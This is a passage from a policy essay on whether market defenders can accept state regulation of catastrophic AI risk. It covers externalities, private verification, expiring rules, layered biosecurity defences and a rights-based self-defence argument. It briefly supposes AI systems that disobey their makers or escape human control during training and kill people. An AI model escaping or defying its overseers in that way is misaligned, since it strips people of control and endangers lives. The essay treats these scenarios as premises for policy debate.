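One easy answer is that this harm is not real. A court that demanded evidence would reject the claim, whereas doctors can measure the harm from a factory's lead dust. The harder cases involve real unhappiness. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh points out that some people are unhappy when others take drugs, or care deeply about how income is distributed or whether anyone builds on the Grand Canyon. If such feelings counted as externalities, almost any act would have one. These feelings are also hard to measure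 and easy to fake, and rewarding them would encourage more of them.

The exception can also spread to ordinary harms without anyone inventing anything. Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, begins with warnings about national security and systems that disobey their makers. Within a few paragraphs, it moves on to children's relationships with chatbots, political bias and the market power of large companies. Each may deserve a law, but a warning about catastrophe doesn't justify one. Ball expects interest groups to exploit the exception too. He told Wiblin that they would capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect their jobs, and pointed to laws that already block AI mental health services.

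Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, thinks private verification has the same weakness. Under that system, which Ball supports, the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether AI companies meet them. The verifiers need access to company secrets and the power to withdraw a certificate, so they still depend on the state's authority. The companies also pay their own assessors, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. If the law treats AI as one thing, a risk from any part of it can justify supervising all of it.

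Stout would regulate access to particular dangerous capabilities. Companies might have to check who is using the most sensitive ones, as banks check their customers, while defensive AI spreads as widely as possible. This is much narrower than requiring a licence to develop AI, and it suits the danger of misuse by customers. It would not stop an accident during training, before there are any customers, and it is useless once a developer has published a model's weights.

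### Limits that would keep it narrow

Four conditions would exclude most invented externalities:

- The harm is death, injury or physical damage to people who have not accepted the risk. Offence and disapproval don't count.
- Whoever proposes the rule explains step by step how the technology could cause the harm, in enough detail for critics to check.
- Ordinary remedies would fail, because no firm could pay for the damage or nobody could correct the mistake.
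- The rule names the dangerous activity, and lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it.

The hurricane argument fails the second condition, and political bias in chatbots fails the first. A chatbot that harms children meets the first two but usually fails the third, since families can sue and the company can change the product. An engineered virus passes if the rule is specific enough.

An AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone would meet the first and third conditions, but people disagree about whether it meets the second. The writers in Breakthrough Journal want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to explain how it would happen. Soares and Yudkowsky believe they have done so, but Andreessen calls their fear a superstition. So although the conditions rule out most bad arguments for control, they don't settle the AI case, which is the most important one.

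The single-incident condition in the state AI laws is a limit of this kind, since it keeps bias, misinformation and lost jobs out of the definition of catastrophe. But the next legislature can remove it. An expiry date gives better protection, because those who want to keep the rule have to win another vote.

A government that wants to keep its powers narrow also has to accept some risk. Ball told Wiblin that making sure nobody could use a freely available model to build a biological weapon would require massive intrusion into private life. He prefers several imperfect defences, including safeguards in AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and rapid vaccine production. If four defences each stop 80 per cent of the attacks that reach them, and they fail independently, one attack in 625 succeeds. That might be good enough if each successful attack kills a few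 hundred people, but it is much less reassuring if one could cause extinction.

AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) also favours ordinary defences over bans on releasing models. It concedes that attackers aren't held back by the slow process of business adoption, and warns that governments that fail to invest in these defences now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. Someone who wants to limit the state could therefore support public spending on vaccines and computer security to avoid broader state powers over AI.

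### Results and rights

Someone who defends markets because they produce good results can accept an exception for catastrophic risks without contradicting herself. Her opposition to regulation is a generalisation from experience, and that experience may not apply to a new kind of danger. She still has to show that a particular rule would do more good than harm, after counting the delay to useful products, the influence of large companies and the abuse of power. If later evidence shows that AI is safe, she should drop the exception.

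Someone who defends markets as a matter of rights can't use that argument. In her view, no one may stop a person who is violating nobody's rights, however many lives a rule would save. To justify the rule, she has to show that the developer is violating rights or is about to.

Self-defence is the market defender's most promising argument for an exception. Suppose a man stacks dynamite on his own land, against his neighbour's wall, and insists that it's only decoration. The neighbour doesn't have to wait until he lights the fuse. Now suppose he means no harm but is building a nuclear reactor in his garage, with far too much confidence in his own skill. One libertarian suggested that the neighbour may use force here too, if a reasonable person would think the project had a high chance of seriously hurting her. Unlike Rothbard's rule, this one doesn't require an overt threat.

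It also lets the builder defend himself by publishing his safety precautions and allowing trusted inspectors to examine the reactor. If he refuses, a reasonable neighbour may conclude that he has something to hide. Announced visits might not be enough, since he could hide problems beforehand. A defender of rights could likewise support safety reports and independent audits for AI companies, because they help establish whether anyone would be justified in stopping the work.

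The weak point of this approach is that it relies on a reasonable person's judgement of the risk. Informed people put the danger from AI anywhere from below 1 per cent to near certainty, so a developer could not tell in advance whether his neighbours had a right to stop him. Some libertarians reject the whole approach for accidental harm. They say someone afraid of a plane crashing into her house should move, but nobody could move away from a disaster that killed everyone.

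Someone who defends markets on the basis of rights must also reject some ways of preventing a catastrophe. They could not accept the worldwide monitoring of computers that Andreessen fears, because almost all the owners of those computers threaten nobody. Someone who defends markets for their results could accept it if the danger were great enough.

A defender of rights usually accepts that the state should protect people from force, so Ball's appeal to national defence seems to suit her. But it gives her a stronger case for regulating developers to prevent accidents, which Ball doubts will happen, than to prevent the misuse he fears. In misuse, the attacker uses force and the developer only supplied the tool. She could easily justify making the developer check his customers, but would find it harder to justify restricting how he trains his models. If a system escaped during training and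 killed people, there would be no criminal to share the blame with the developer.
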